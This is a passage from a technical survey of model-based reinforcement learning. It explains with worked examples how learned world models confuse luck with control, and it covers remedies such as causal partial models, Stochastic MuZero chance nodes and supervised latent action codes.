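A model with random transitions can still get values wrong if its training stays the same. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that MuZero's loss favours random models with too little variance, even if their values are wrong. Suppose 60 percent of the bears are teddies, an encounter with a teddy is worth 1 and one with a grizzly 0, and the model must generate either a teddy or a grizzly. Training compares the value of the generated bear with that of the real one. These values differ 48 percent of the time if the model has the correct probabilities, but only 40 percent of the time if it always generates a teddy. The loss therefore favours the model that always generates a teddy, which gives the forest a value of 1 instead of 0.6. The paper proposes a corrected loss and finds that the correction matters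 for learning with random models.

### Causally correct partial models

Rezende and colleagues' repair doesn't require the model to predict the bear. The designer builds the agent, and can therefore choose and record any quantity in its computation that lies between what it sees and what it does. If the action depends on the bear only through this quantity z, then z blocks the confounding path. It is called a backdoor variable, and the general correction is

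p(y | do(x)) = E_z[p(y | z, x)]

In words, the model predicts the result y separately for each value of z and averages over z at its natural frequency.

A simple choice for z is the intended action. Suppose the agent decides to hug or run, and then, with probability ε, replaces that decision with a random one. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 visits to the forest if ε = 0.01 and the agent always intended the right action.

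| Intended action | Executed action | Episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | 4,975 | 1 |
| Hug | Run | 25 | 0 |
| Run | Hug | 25 | −0.5 |
| Run | Run | 4,975 | 0 |

An ordinary partial model pools all 5,000 hugs and predicts a reward of 0.9925. A causal partial model separates them by the agent's intention. It learns that the agent will intend to hug half the time, and that hugging is worth 1 after an intention to hug and −0.5 after an intention to run. The best plan is to follow the intention, which earns an average reward of 0.5.

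Both models learn from the same 25 unlucky hugs, so random exploration alone is not enough. The agent would have to act at random more than 53 percent of the time before the ordinary model recommended staying at home. The causal model needs only enough random actions to learn what each action does after each intention. Without any random actions, the third row would be empty and the model's prediction there would be a guess.

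During planning, the model generates an intention, the planner chooses an action, and the model uses both to compute its next internal state. The intention has only as many possible values as there are actions, so the search tree stays small even when the observations are detailed images. A richer z, such as the probabilities that the policy gives each action, may contain more information about the situation but is harder to predict. Using the agent's whole internal state as z provides the most information but takes the most computation.

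A causal partial model can only evaluate policies that react to the starting state, earlier actions and z. If the recorded agent ignored the bear, its intentions contain no information about which bear appeared, and the best plan within the model is to always hug, which has a value of 0.25. If the recorded agent always reacted wrongly, the planner can do the opposite of each intention and reach 0.5. In the analysis of random policies, the best value under the causal model was never below the recorded policy's value, and the agent could always achieve that best value in the real environment.

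### Tests in the forest, a game and a maze

Rezende and colleagues tested learned models of both kinds. On the bear problem with the option of staying at home, they used expectimax, a search that takes the maximum at the agent's decisions and the average at chance nodes. The search failed only with the ordinary partial model, where it consistently chose the forest. This error appeared only when the search looked far enough ahead to include the choice between hugging and running, so deeper planning made the result worse.

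In another test, the agent learned its policy entirely from episodes that the model generated. The recorded agent had visited the forest half the time and reacted correctly to 90 percent of the bears. With the ordinary model, the new policy earned less than 0.6 while the model predicted more than 0.6. With the causal model, the policy earned the full 0.6 and the prediction was correct. These results held over 50 runs.

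MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, was a harder test. All models learned from data from the same previously trained player. Planning earned visibly less reward with the ordinary model than with the causal one, under both expectimax and MuZero-style search. With the causal model, MuZero-style search found a much better policy than the original player's.

The last test used a three-dimensional maze in which food appears at random on the left or the right. A trained agent turns towards the food, so a model that receives the agent's turns but not the food's location tends to generate food wherever the agent goes. The causal model generated food in about half of its imagined episodes, which is the correct rate. But later in training, when the agent's actions hardly varied, the causal model also began to generate too much food. Rezende and colleagues say that continued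 random exploration avoids this.

These tests cover changes in the agent's policy. The correction does not make the model robust to other changes, such as more grizzlies in the forest.

### A sequence model that learns from its own guesses

In the prize-or-frog problem from the first section, an expert who knows where the prize is opens the right one of two boxes. *Shaking the foundations* uses it to explain a failure of models that generate actions one after another and read their own output as input. Such a model starts by choosing a box at random. It then treats that choice as if the expert had made it, and since the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, the model infers that the prize is in box 1. It now predicts a prize with certainty:

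P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½

The paper calls this a self-delusion, and with repeated choices it can outweigh contrary evidence. Suppose one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model that imitates the expert but is not told which arm is best starts by giving each arm a 20 percent chance of being the best. It pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as its own intervention, the loss lowers arm 3's chance to 8 percent. But if it treats the pull as the expert's, the choice counts six to one in favour of arm 3 and the loss only three to one against, so the chance rises to 33 percent. After five losses in a row on arm 3, it would be 89 percent.

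The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each version. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on a wrong arm in two runs, and in one of these it pulled the same losing arm 19 times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why the two versions behaved differently.

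The proposed remedy is counterfactual teaching. The model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the episode continues with the model's own. The model therefore learns to imitate the expert without treating its own actions as evidence about the hidden fact. The problem largely disappears if the model's observations already reveal that fact.

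Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a correction that needs no expert. They trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock by flipping 15 switches. The first ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the last five had random settings that only the experts knew. Because experts always flipped the right switches, the model learned that the padlock opens once the player has flipped the last ones, and so it overestimated its own chance of success. Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labelled its wrong attempts as failures, and trained it further on these games. The divergence between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, because it still had to guess the last five settings.

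### The lever, the door and the light

In the lever example from the first section, an open door brings a reward and also switches on a light. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* turns this into a small simulation with a number X for the door and a number Z for the light. The action changes X, Z follows X with some noise, and the reward depends only on X.

The proposed method, C-MBPO, collects transitions with a random policy and tests which variables remain related once the others are known. Once the state of the door is known, the light does not help predict the reward, so the method removes the link between them. It then trains a separate model to predict each variable from its direct causes, and improves the policy on episodes that these models generate.

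The paper compares C-MBPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns without a model, and MBPO, which trains SAC on episodes from an ordinary learned model. In the original simulation, SAC and MBPO both earned an average of 18.6 per episode, and C-MBPO earned 19.1. When the light stayed fixed at 0, as if it had broken, SAC fell to 17.6 and MBPO to 17.0, while C-MBPO still earned 19.1. When the light's response to the door was reversed, SAC fell to 9.6 and MBPO to 1.3. The paper attributes MBPO's steep drop to the fact that both its policy and the model that generates its training episodes rely on the light.

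All three methods did about equally well before anyone tampered with the light, so wrongly treating the light as controllable does little harm while the light still follows the door. The simulation also has only two state variables. Its results are evidence more about robustness to a changed environment than about agents taking bad gambles.

C-MBPO also needs the door to be observed. The paper's proof that the method can recover the causal links assumes that no unobserved variable influences both a possible cause and its supposed effect. In the forest example, leaving the bear out of the data violates this assumption, and no test on the remaining variables would reveal the mistake.

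### More data, or different data

Collecting more recordings of the same kind doesn't remove a hidden confounder. *Shaking the foundations* argues that this is true of any record of an expert, even one that contains every possible sequence of actions and observations. If the model chooses a different action from the expert, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the model's action can't show this either, because the hidden fact may have been different in that episode.

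Passive data can be enough if it includes the confounder. If the bear is recorded, a model can learn the reward for each combination of bear and action, then average over the bears. But each combination has to occur in the data. If the recorded agent never hugged a grizzly, the model can't learn the reward for doing so, however much of that agent's data it has.

Interventions can supply the missing information, but only if the model can distinguish them from the other data. Suppose a designer adds 100 random openings to 10,000 expert episodes of prize-or-frog. A model trained only on the random openings would estimate the chance of a prize at about 50 percent, while one trained on all the data pooled would estimate it at 99.5 percent.

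Training on an agent's own behaviour works as an intervention only if the agent lacks the hidden information when it acts. The padlock player had to guess the last settings, so its attempts broke the link between flipping a switch and being right. The agent in the forest, however, can see whether it has met a bear or a teddy before it acts. It enters expecting 1 and hugs only teddies, so every hug it adds to the training data earned 1. This is probably why the agent using the ordinary partial model kept entering the forest, and why Rezende and colleagues record the agent's intention as well as its action.

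## Tree search with separate nodes for chance

Rezende and colleagues corrected the bear problem by recording what the agent intended to do. Another remedy is to have the model predict the chance event and to give that event its own node in the search tree. At that node, the planner averages over the possible outcomes before it chooses the next action. Expectimax does this with rules supplied by a programmer, but a learned model first has to learn from its data what the chance events are.

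### Chess with a hidden opponent

In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) made chess, a deterministic game, unpredictable by hiding the opponent's moves. Their agent sees the board only on its own turn. The opponent's move counts as part of the environment, so the same move by the agent can lead to many different boards.

The agents learned from about 3.5 million recorded chess games between people. One version of MuZero saw and searched over both players' moves. A single-player version with the same type of network saw and searched over only its own moves. Each agent played 200 games, half of them as white, against Stockfish 10, a strong chess program, at skill level 15. The single-player version did far worse than the two-player version, and got even worse with more simulations per move.

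Suppose a player attacks a rook and captures it on the next move. In recorded games, this happens mostly when the opponent has overlooked the threat, since otherwise the rook would have moved away. A model given only the player's own moves will therefore predict that "attack, capture" wins a rook. As with the hug in the forest, the second move is evidence of a hidden event, here the opponent's oversight, when a recorded player makes it but not when a planner imagines it. More simulations find more such sequences, which is probably why they did harm.

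Planners that exploit ordinary model errors also get worse with more search, so a decline does not prove this error. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence, because the main difference between them was whether they could see the opponent's moves.

### A learned code for the opponent's reply

Ozair and colleagues use a vector-quantised autoencoder to represent the missing move. An encoder reads the boards before and after the opponent's reply, together with the agent's own moves, and produces a vector. The method replaces this vector with a code, which is the nearest entry in a learned list. A decoder then reconstructs the new board from the earlier boards, the agent's moves and the code. Because the decoder already has everything else, the code only has to describe what the opponent did. The chess model uses two lists of 128 entries and combines one entry from each, so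 there are 128² = 16,384 possible codes.

A second network learns to predict the player's action, then the code that follows, then the next action, and so on. It also estimates a value after each step. The search uses only this network, so it runs without generating board positions.

Like the recorded intention in the previous section, the code can remove the confounding. Once the model is given the opponent's reply, the player's next move adds no information about that reply. Codes can be added to old games because they are computed from the boards alone, whereas recording intentions requires access to the agent that produces the data. But this only works if the code keeps everything the recorded player reacted to. A short list of codes may lose some of this information, and lengthening it gives the search more branches to explore.

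At the agent's own moves, the search works much as in MuZero. At a chance node, it picks the code k with the highest

Q̂(s, k) + P(k | s) · U(s, k)

Here P is the predicted probability of the code, and U is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits that code more often. The designer's choice of Q̂ determines how the planner treats chance.

| Setting | Q̂ | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Q | Favours codes that are good for the agent, as in joint maximisation |
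| Neutral | 0 | Visits codes in proportion to their probability, so it averages |
| Adversarial | −Q | Favours codes that are bad for the agent, as in worst-case planning |

The neutral setting averages because, without Q̂, the search picks the code with the highest P(k)/(1 + N(k)), where N(k) is the number of earlier visits to that code. A code with a probability of 60 percent therefore gets about 60 percent of the visits in the long run. The value of the agent's move is the average result of these visits, so it approaches the expected value.

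With the adversarial setting, the agent played as well against Stockfish as the version of MuZero that could see both players' moves. The neutral setting played worse, and more simulations did not help. Ozair and colleagues explain that it averages over the replies of human players with a wide range of ratings, whereas Stockfish often replies differently. The adversarial setting works in chess because the opponent is trying to find the worst reply for the agent. With dice or ordinary traffic, it could make the agent as overcautious as SPLT sometimes was. Ozair and colleagues did not report chess results for the cooperative setting, which assumes that the opponent is trying to help.

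They also tested how well such codes predict the future in a three-dimensional maze with apples in random places. Each model received the first 16 frames of an episode and generated 1,000 continuations, and its score was the error of the best one. A deterministic network, which blurs the possible futures into one average picture, did much worse than the models with latent variables. This score shows whether the model can generate the real future, but not whether it gives that future the right probability, which a planner needs to average correctly.

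Ozair and colleagues also propose codes that each cover several moves, but leave them largely to future work. Such a code would mix the agent's moves with the opponent's replies unless something kept them separate. A planner that maximised over these codes would plan as if the agent controlled the opponent, and one that averaged over them would plan as if the agent did not control its own moves.

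### How Stochastic MuZero plans

In *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, Antonoglou and colleagues (2022) built chance codes into MuZero. Their system, Stochastic MuZero, splits each turn into two parts separated by an afterstate.

One of the test games was 2048. The player slides all the tiles on a four-by-four board in one direction, and equal tiles that meet merge into one of twice the value. The game then adds a tile in a random empty cell, either a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1 (Guei, 2023, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). The player's choice completely determines the afterstate, which is the board after the slide and before the new tile appears.

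As in MuZero, the search starts from an internal state. It computes each imagined turn in four steps:

1. Given a state and an action, a network computes the afterstate.
2. Another network estimates the afterstate's value and predicts a probability for each chance code.
3. The search draws a code, and the dynamics network combines it with the afterstate to produce the next state and the reward.
4. A prediction network evaluates the new state, as in MuZero.

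The search tree therefore alternates between decision nodes for states and chance nodes for afterstates. At a decision node, the search chooses an action much as MuZero does. At a chance node, it draws a code from the predicted distribution (Synced, 2022). Good results in earlier simulations do not make the search more likely to draw the same code again. Each new estimate updates the values of all the nodes along the path, so an action's value averages over chance.

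Each code leads to its own decision node, so the agent can react to a chance event after it happens. In the coin game, the chance node comes after the call, so the search values both calls at 0 and the agent takes the sure 5. If the agent pays to look under the cup, the chance node comes before the call, and the agent can call heads in one branch and tails in the other.

This works only if a code contains nothing that the agent won't have observed by that point. Suppose the encoder's training inputs showed the coin under the cup, and the encoder used different codes for heads and tails as soon as the agent entered. The search would then call the coin correctly in each branch and value entering at 10. Separate chance nodes would not prevent this, because the code would reveal the coin too early.

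During training, an encoder assigns a code to the actual next observation. The dynamics network receives this code, so it can learn a different next state for each outcome. The afterstate network learns to predict the code without access to the observation, and its probabilities should approach the frequencies in the data. When the agent plans, the next observation doesn't exist yet, so the search uses the predicted probabilities in place of the encoder.

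Stochastic MuZero learns codes that help predict rewards, values and actions. Unlike the chess model, it has no decoder that reconstructs the observation, so two outcomes can share a code if the difference between them doesn't affect those predictions.

### The same tree searched twice

Suppose a player of 2048 can slide left or up, and only the value of the new tile matters, not its position. After seeing the tile, the player chooses between two further moves, X and Y. The table shows the score for each sequence.

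| First move | New tile | Probability | Score after X | Score after Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| Left | 4 | 0.1 | 200 | 30 |
| Up | 2 | 0.9 | 70 | 50 |
| Up | 4 | 0.1 | 20 | 60 |

The player sees the tile before choosing between X and Y, so a search should pick the better of the two for each tile. This gives values of 40 and 200 after sliding left, and 70 and 60 after sliding up.

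A search that maximises over the codes picks the best tile for each move. It values left at 200 and up at 70, so it slides left. A search that averages over the codes values left at 0.9 · 40 + 0.1 · 200 = 56 and up at 0.9 · 70 + 0.1 · 60 = 69, so it slides up. Both searches use the same model with the same correct probabilities, but the maximising one averages 13 points less.

The difference comes from how each setting divides its simulations between the tiles. Of 100 simulations that slide left and draw the tile at random, about 90 return 40 and 10 return 200, for an average of 56. With the cooperative setting, the search would keep choosing the 4 after finding it. If 95 of the 100 simulations chose the 4, the search would estimate the value of sliding left as 192.

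### Results on 2048, backgammon and Go

Antonoglou and colleagues report that Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best existing results in a set of games including 2048 and backgammon. Synced reports that it clearly outperformed MuZero in stochastic environments. It played Go as well as MuZero did. Go has no chance events, so the model can give nearly all the probability to a single code, and the search then works almost as it does in MuZero.

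For 2048, HyperAI's entry for *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* lists average scores of 300,000 for MuZero, 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero, and 500,000 for AlphaZero with a perfect simulator. These figures are heavily rounded, so small differences would not be visible. If they are roughly right, planning with the learned model worked about as well as planning with the real rules, and MuZero scored lower mostly because it could not represent chance.

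A program with exact rules and a simpler learning method has scored higher. It learns values for small patterns of tiles and uses expectimax search. Guei reports that it averages 625,377 points and reaches the 32,768 tile in 72 percent of games. The program starts with high values for unfamiliar positions to encourage exploration, but its search still averages over the possible new tiles.

### What chance nodes cost

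Chance nodes make the tree much wider. With six empty cells in 2048, a new 2 or 4 can appear in 12 ways, so four slides can lead to 48 boards. If the number of empty cells stayed the same, three turns would produce 48³ = 110,592 sequences, compared with 4³ = 64 for slides alone. A search with a fixed number of simulations therefore can't look as far ahead, unless the model learns to merge outcomes that hardly matter.

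With few simulations, luck can also distort the averages. In the small tree above, suppose the search runs five simulations through each first move. In 41 percent of searches, at least one of the five simulations that slide left will draw a 4. Left's average is then at least 72, while up's can't exceed 70, so the search makes the wrong move. With 50 simulations through each move, it makes the wrong move only about 3 percent of the time. A search that maximised over the codes would keep choosing left no matter how many simulations it ran.

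The neutral rule in the chess model avoids random draws but can miss rare events. An outcome with a probability of 1 percent is first visited at about the hundredth simulation through that node. Random draws would have a 39 percent chance of including it at least once in 50 simulations. Either search may therefore miss a fatal accident this rare, and the neutral rule will certainly miss it if the budget is small.

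Averaging also depends on the learned probabilities. If the model estimated the chance of a 4 at more than about 18 percent, when the true chance is 10 percent, sliding left would look better even with unlimited simulations.

### Stochastic planners in 2026

*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, a relative of Stochastic MuZero, to measure how rule changes affect a puzzle's difficulty. The player places one of several available blocks on an eight-by-eight grid, scores a point for each completed line and receives a random replacement block. The planner saves simulations by repeatedly dropping the weaker candidate moves at the root of the tree. At chance nodes, it draws outcomes according to their predicted probabilities, so it averages over them.

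The agent's average reward at the end of training was 39 with one block available at a time, 4,126 with two, and 6,544 with three, close to the cap of 6,750. Showing the agent which blocks would come next also made the game easier, though less so than giving it more blocks to choose from. A preview tells the agent the outcome of a chance variable before it acts. Wang and colleagues did not test a planner that could choose its next block, so we can't tell from their scores how much averaging over chance outcomes contributed.

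*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) models businesses in which some consequences are certain and others are not. A large language model writes code for the certain ones, such as paying for a new amusement park ride. It also helps work out which random quantities, such as customer satisfaction and the number of customers, influence each other. Neural networks then learn the probabilities from data.

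CASSANDRA's search tree has no separate chance nodes. Each node stands for a sequence of actions and represents the distribution of states that could follow. The planner samples new futures from the start of the tree whenever it evaluates a node, which implies that it averages over them. But later actions in the plan can't depend on what happened earlier. In the small tree above, this planner would value up followed by X at 0.9 · 70 + 0.1 · 20 = 65 and up followed by Y at 51. It would value up at 65 instead of 69, and if a third move guaranteed 67, it would wrongly choose that move. The planner underestimates the agent's influence, but planning again after each action limits the harm.

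In the amusement-park simulator, the CASSANDRA agent was still solvent after 50 days in 95 percent of runs. One baseline used WALL-E, in which a language model predicts the next state. Its planner simulated several first actions and chose the one with the single highest-scoring future. If those futures include luck, this is the shortcut to joint maximisation described in the first section. This agent survived 50 days in 8 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent when the same world model was used with a tree search. The difference was clearer after 10 days, when 66 percent of runs survived with the tree search and 26 percent without it. The two planners also looked different distances ahead, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging over futures rather than taking the best one.

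A comparison in CASSANDRA shows that a planner can average over sampled futures and still get the odds wrong. One version predicted each random quantity independently of the others. Suppose a promotion works only when a shop is both busy and clean. If each condition holds half the time but a busy shop is never clean, independent predictions put the chance of success at 25 percent when it is actually zero. In a coffee-shop simulator, the independent version's prediction errors were about as small as the full model's, but its agent finished with an average budget of 4,853, compared with 9,951 for the full model's agent. In the park, it survived 50 days in only 29 percent of runs. Lymperopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their system requires someone to specify which quantities are random.

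*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) addresses robots that can't see their goal. If a robot has to find a fridge outside its field of view, a model that predicts only one future may place the fridge where it stood in the training kitchens. EpicWorldModel instead turns random noise into a possible future view, represented as a latent vector, so different noise produces a different future for the same actions.

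For each candidate plan, the planner draws ten noise vectors and calculates

Σᵢ ‖ẑᵢ − z_g‖² − β · U

Here ẑᵢ is the i-th predicted future, z_g represents the goal, U is the variance of the predictions, and β is its weight. The planner picks the plan with the lowest total. Every plan has the same number of futures, so summing the distances ranks plans as averaging would, apart from the scale of the variance term. EpicWorldModel therefore scores a plan on all its predicted futures, not just the best one.

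Suppose the squared distance to the goal is 0 if the robot sees the fridge and 1 if it doesn't. Turning right reveals the fridge in half the futures, so the average squared distance is 0.5. If walking forward always gives 0.4, a planner that averages over futures and has no variance term walks forward. A planner that keeps the best of ten futures almost always finds one with the fridge on the right, so it turns right as if that guaranteed success.

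The variance term encourages the robot to look around. In this example, the variance after turning right is 0.25, so with averaged distances the robot turns right once β exceeds 0.4. The average squared distance already penalises uncertainty, because it equals the squared distance of the average prediction plus the variance. The weights that Feng and colleagues tested, up to 1, can at most cancel this penalty, so they don't create a net reward for gambling. The term is only a rough substitute for the value of information, because it equally rewards randomness that looking can't resolve.

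In 60 simulated kitchen episodes per method, a deterministic model succeeded 45 percent of the time. One version of EpicWorldModel succeeded 71.7 percent of the time without the variance term and 80 percent with it. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the variance term raised the success rate from one in six episodes to five in six. When the fridge was almost fully visible, successes fell from 21 to 19 out of 22. These groups are small, and Feng and colleagues only compared using several futures with using one, so they did not test whether averaging over futures works better than taking the best one.

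### Noise in the policy and noise in the world

The planner in *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) also uses random noise to search for a goal, but it deliberately keeps the noise with the best predicted result. This noise belongs to the agent's policy. A network turns each noise vector into a short sequence of actions, and a deterministic world model predicts where those actions lead. The planner makes small random changes to the best noise vectors found so far and keeps any change that improves the predicted progress towards the goal.

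A planner can legitimately choose the best noise when the noise generates the agent's actions, because the agent can carry out whichever actions result. Choosing the best noise in EpicWorldModel would mean choosing where the fridge stands, which the agent does not control. A designer can distinguish these two kinds of noise by checking whether changing the noise changes the agent's commands. If the commands stay the same and only the predicted outcome changes, the planner should average over the noise.

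Searching the policy's noise limits planner overfitting more than searching raw actions does, because the policy learned from recorded behaviour and most noise vectors produce familiar actions. Across 30 datasets of locomotion and manipulation tasks, cross-entropy planners succeeded 10.0 percent of the time when they searched raw actions and 40.2 percent when they searched the noise. The policy succeeded 28.0 percent of the time without search, and VPFlow succeeded 52.1 percent of the time.

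Luck can still bias VPFlow's value estimates. During training, Hu and Xu pair each state only with goals that the recorded episode later reached, and the network learns to predict a value based on how many steps this took. This is another form of conditioning on success. In the ticket game, the training data for the goal of having 100 would include only the buyers who won, so VPFlow could overrate the ticket even though it searches only over its own actions.

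## Learning which changes in the world an agent can cause

To separate the effects of an agent's actions from chance, a designer needs to know those actions, but most video doesn't record them. A video may show a robot arm moving while a person walks past, but not what the robot's operator did. Some methods try to infer the actions from the video alone. Others are given the actions and try to learn which parts of the scene respond to them. If either kind of method wrongly attributes a chance event to the agent's actions, a planner can treat that event as controllable.

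### Actions inferred from video

A latent action model learns from pairs of successive frames, o and o′. An inverse model looks at both frames and produces a short code z, the latent action. A forward model receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame:

z = g(o, o′)

ô′ = f(o, z)

Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction ô′ and the real frame o′. The code has to be small, because otherwise it could contain the whole second frame. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) presents LAPO, the best-known method of this kind. LAPO limits the code to a fixed list of entries. The hope is that the shortest description of a change is the action that caused it. LAPO then labels the whole video collection with codes, trains a policy to imitate them, and uses a small set of recordings with real actions to translate codes into commands.

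Genie (Bruce et al., 2024) learned from videos of games. Its world model generates the next frame from the current frame and one of the codes, so the codes work like the buttons of a game controller. A planner could also search for the sequence of codes with the best predicted result.

Suppose silent footage shows people playing the ticket game. In the first frame, a player stands at a counter. In the next, the player holds five coins, a losing ticket or a winning ticket. A model with three codes can reconstruct every clip perfectly by giving each ending its own code. A planner that searches over these codes will pick the code for the winning ticket and expect 100. All-outcomes determinisation likewise gave FF-Replan a separate action for each outcome, but here the model learns the split from the footage.

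With only two codes, the model must merge two of the endings. If winning and losing tickets look alike, it will merge those, and the resulting code, "bought a ticket", is a proper action. But if a win sets off lights that fill the screen, the model may reconstruct the footage better by keeping the win separate and merging the losers with the people who didn't play. The choice depends on how often each difference occurs and how much it changes the picture, not on who caused it.

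### The largest changes get into the code first

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, prove a version of this for a simplified model in which every step is linear. The second frame is the sum of the first frame, the change q caused by the agent's action, and the change ε caused by everything else, such as other people or a shaking camera:

o′ = o + q + ε

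If q and ε are uncorrelated with the current frame, training the model amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε. This technique summarises data by the directions in which they vary most, and it cannot distinguish q from ε.

Suppose a robot arm changes the picture by +1 or −1, a pedestrian independently changes other pixels by +2 or −2, and the code is a single number. A code that records the arm leaves an average squared error of 4, while one that records the pedestrian leaves an error of 1, so training favours recording the pedestrian. If the pedestrian changed the picture by only +0.5 or −0.5, recording the arm would leave an error of 0.25, and training would favour recording the arm.

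Zhang and colleagues' simulations show the same reversal. Each frame consisted of 128 numbers, and the agent and the other agents each had eight-dimensional actions. The code recorded the agent's actions first when the others' effects were half as strong as the agent's, but recorded the others' actions first when their effects were twice as strong. In the second case, the code included the others' actions whatever its length. Independent noise spread evenly over the frame did almost no harm at half the agent's strength, because it adds the same variance in every direction and so doesn't change which directions vary most.

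In the simulations, codes also contained less information about the recorded agent's actions when its policy was more predictable. If a driver always brakes at a certain bend, the forward model can predict the braking from the first frame, so the code doesn't need to record it. This leaves more room in the code for whatever can't be predicted from the first frame, including luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend recordings with more random behaviour. They also found that training the code to predict the real action in 1 percent of the examples was enough for it to capture the agent's actions despite the stronger disturbance.

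A shorter code isn't a reliable remedy. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, point out that the forward model receives only the first frame and the code. If a person walks into view in the second frame, that information can reach the prediction only through the code. They prove that, in the linear model, if outside events can change the picture in every direction, every code that minimises the training loss contains some information about those events.

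Lee and colleagues also tested a trained model called LAPA on videos of robot arms, each paired with an altered version in which a different, simulated robot made the same movements. They gave the inverse model the first frame of the original video and the second frame of the altered one, then applied the resulting code to the original first frame. The forward model produced a picture that looked like the altered robot, whereas a code containing only the movement would have led it to show the original robot after that movement. Compared with ordinary reconstructions, the image quality was 7.3 decibels lower when judged against the original robot (about 5.4 times the squared error) and only 1.9 decibels lower when judged against the altered one (about 1.5 times).

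### Moving backgrounds and shaking cameras

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much such disturbances weaken a policy in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. They recorded 5,000 episodes for each of four simulated bodies that had to run, hop or walk. In the disturbed version, one of 60 videos played in the background, the camera shook and the body changed colour. They chose the hardest setting in which a policy trained to imitate the real actions could still match the expert, so that any remaining weakness would come from the codes.

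LAPO did poorly in this setting, and simple imitation of the few available action labels did better. Nikulin and colleagues then modified LAPO to create LAOM. They dropped the fixed list of codes, let the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart, enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, and predicted a compact summary of the next frame instead of its pixels. The codes improved eightfold as measured by a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the real action from the code, but the resulting policies improved by at most a factor of two.

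A linear probe shows whether the code contains the action, but not what else it contains. Nikulin and colleagues enlarged the code because the model couldn't distinguish the agent's movements from the background, so the surest way to capture the actions was to capture everything. That may be acceptable if a later step extracts the actions. But it would be about the worst solution for a planner that chooses whole codes, because a code that describes the entire change also describes every chance event in it.

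Labels helped much more. When the model also had to predict the real actions for about 2.5 percent of the data, the policies reached 44 percent of the score of a policy trained on all the action labels. This was about four times the score without supervision (4.2 in the abstract, 4.3 in the introduction). Supervision also made small codes practical. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16 percent with supervision and 63 percent without it. A small supervised code should also be safer for planning, since it has less room for unrelated events. However, when the labels came from an agent with a different body than the one in the videos, the supervised method did no better than imitating the labeled actions alone.

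Several remedies need few or no action labels. Lee and colleagues show why two of them make codes more consistent. The first takes the code from one version of a scene and uses it to reconstruct another, so only changes common to both versions are useful. The second trains the code to predict something that outside events barely affect, such as the action or the optical flow (the apparent motion of each part of the picture). *Segment to Focus* (2026) aims to keep distractors out of the code without using any action labels to learn it.

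Each remedy removes only certain disturbances. Filming a scene from two angles helps remove the camera's own movement, but a pedestrian stepping aside appears in both videos and also produces optical flow. With these methods, the code can therefore still include the kind of event that a planner would benefit from controlling.

### What a planner would do with such codes

None of these studies tested whether a planner that chooses the codes counts on events it can't cause. Zhang and colleagues measured what the codes contain, and Nikulin and colleagues measured how well policies performed after imitating them. Lee and colleagues report that their remedies improve control when distractors are present, but better control doesn't directly measure the planning error.

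Imitation is a poor way to detect this error because an imitating policy doesn't search for the best code. It would output "the pedestrian steps aside" about as often as pedestrians did so in similar situations. The extra information makes the codes harder to predict and to translate into commands, which weakens the policy without making it rely on lucky outcomes.

A direct test would make the reward depend on a chance event, let a planner choose codes, and compare the predicted return with the return the agent gets when the codes are translated into commands. Lee and colleagues built a small grid world that would suit this test. A square moves around the top three rows of a four-by-four grid, while the pixels in the bottom row light up at random. As the random pixels became brighter, the ordinary model's codes increasingly described them. If each lit pixel earned a reward, a planner would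 probably choose codes for which the model predicts as many lit pixels as possible, although no command can light them.

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, come closest to testing planning. They trained their model on a large collection of online videos, and a code in the model can represent a man entering the room. They count his entrance as an action by someone in the scene, although for a robot it is a chance event, and they show that the model can apply such actions to other videos.

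Garrido and colleagues' planner uses the cross-entropy method to search over real commands. A small network, the controller, learns to convert each command and the preceding frames into a code. The planner therefore can't select "a man enters" unless some command leads the controller to that code. On a robot-arm task, this approach worked about as well as a similar model trained with real actions from the start. Garrido and colleagues leave planning directly over codes largely to future work.

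The controller stops the planner from choosing chance events, but it doesn't average over their consequences. It is trained to minimise squared error, so its output for each command tends towards the average of the codes that followed that command. Suppose a pedestrian in the robot's path steps left half the time and right half the time. The average code might describe a pedestrian who stays in the middle, which never happens. A better model would have separate inputs for the agent's action and for chance, so that the planner could choose the action and draw the chance input at random. Garrido and colleagues describe such a model for stochastic environments but use a single code in their own.

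They also tested whether codes copy the next frame. When they spliced unrelated videos together, the prediction error at the cut was 2.0 to 2.5 times the usual error, so the codes couldn't describe a completely new scene. This doesn't contradict the robot-swapping test, because a code too small to describe a whole scene may still be able to describe one pedestrian.

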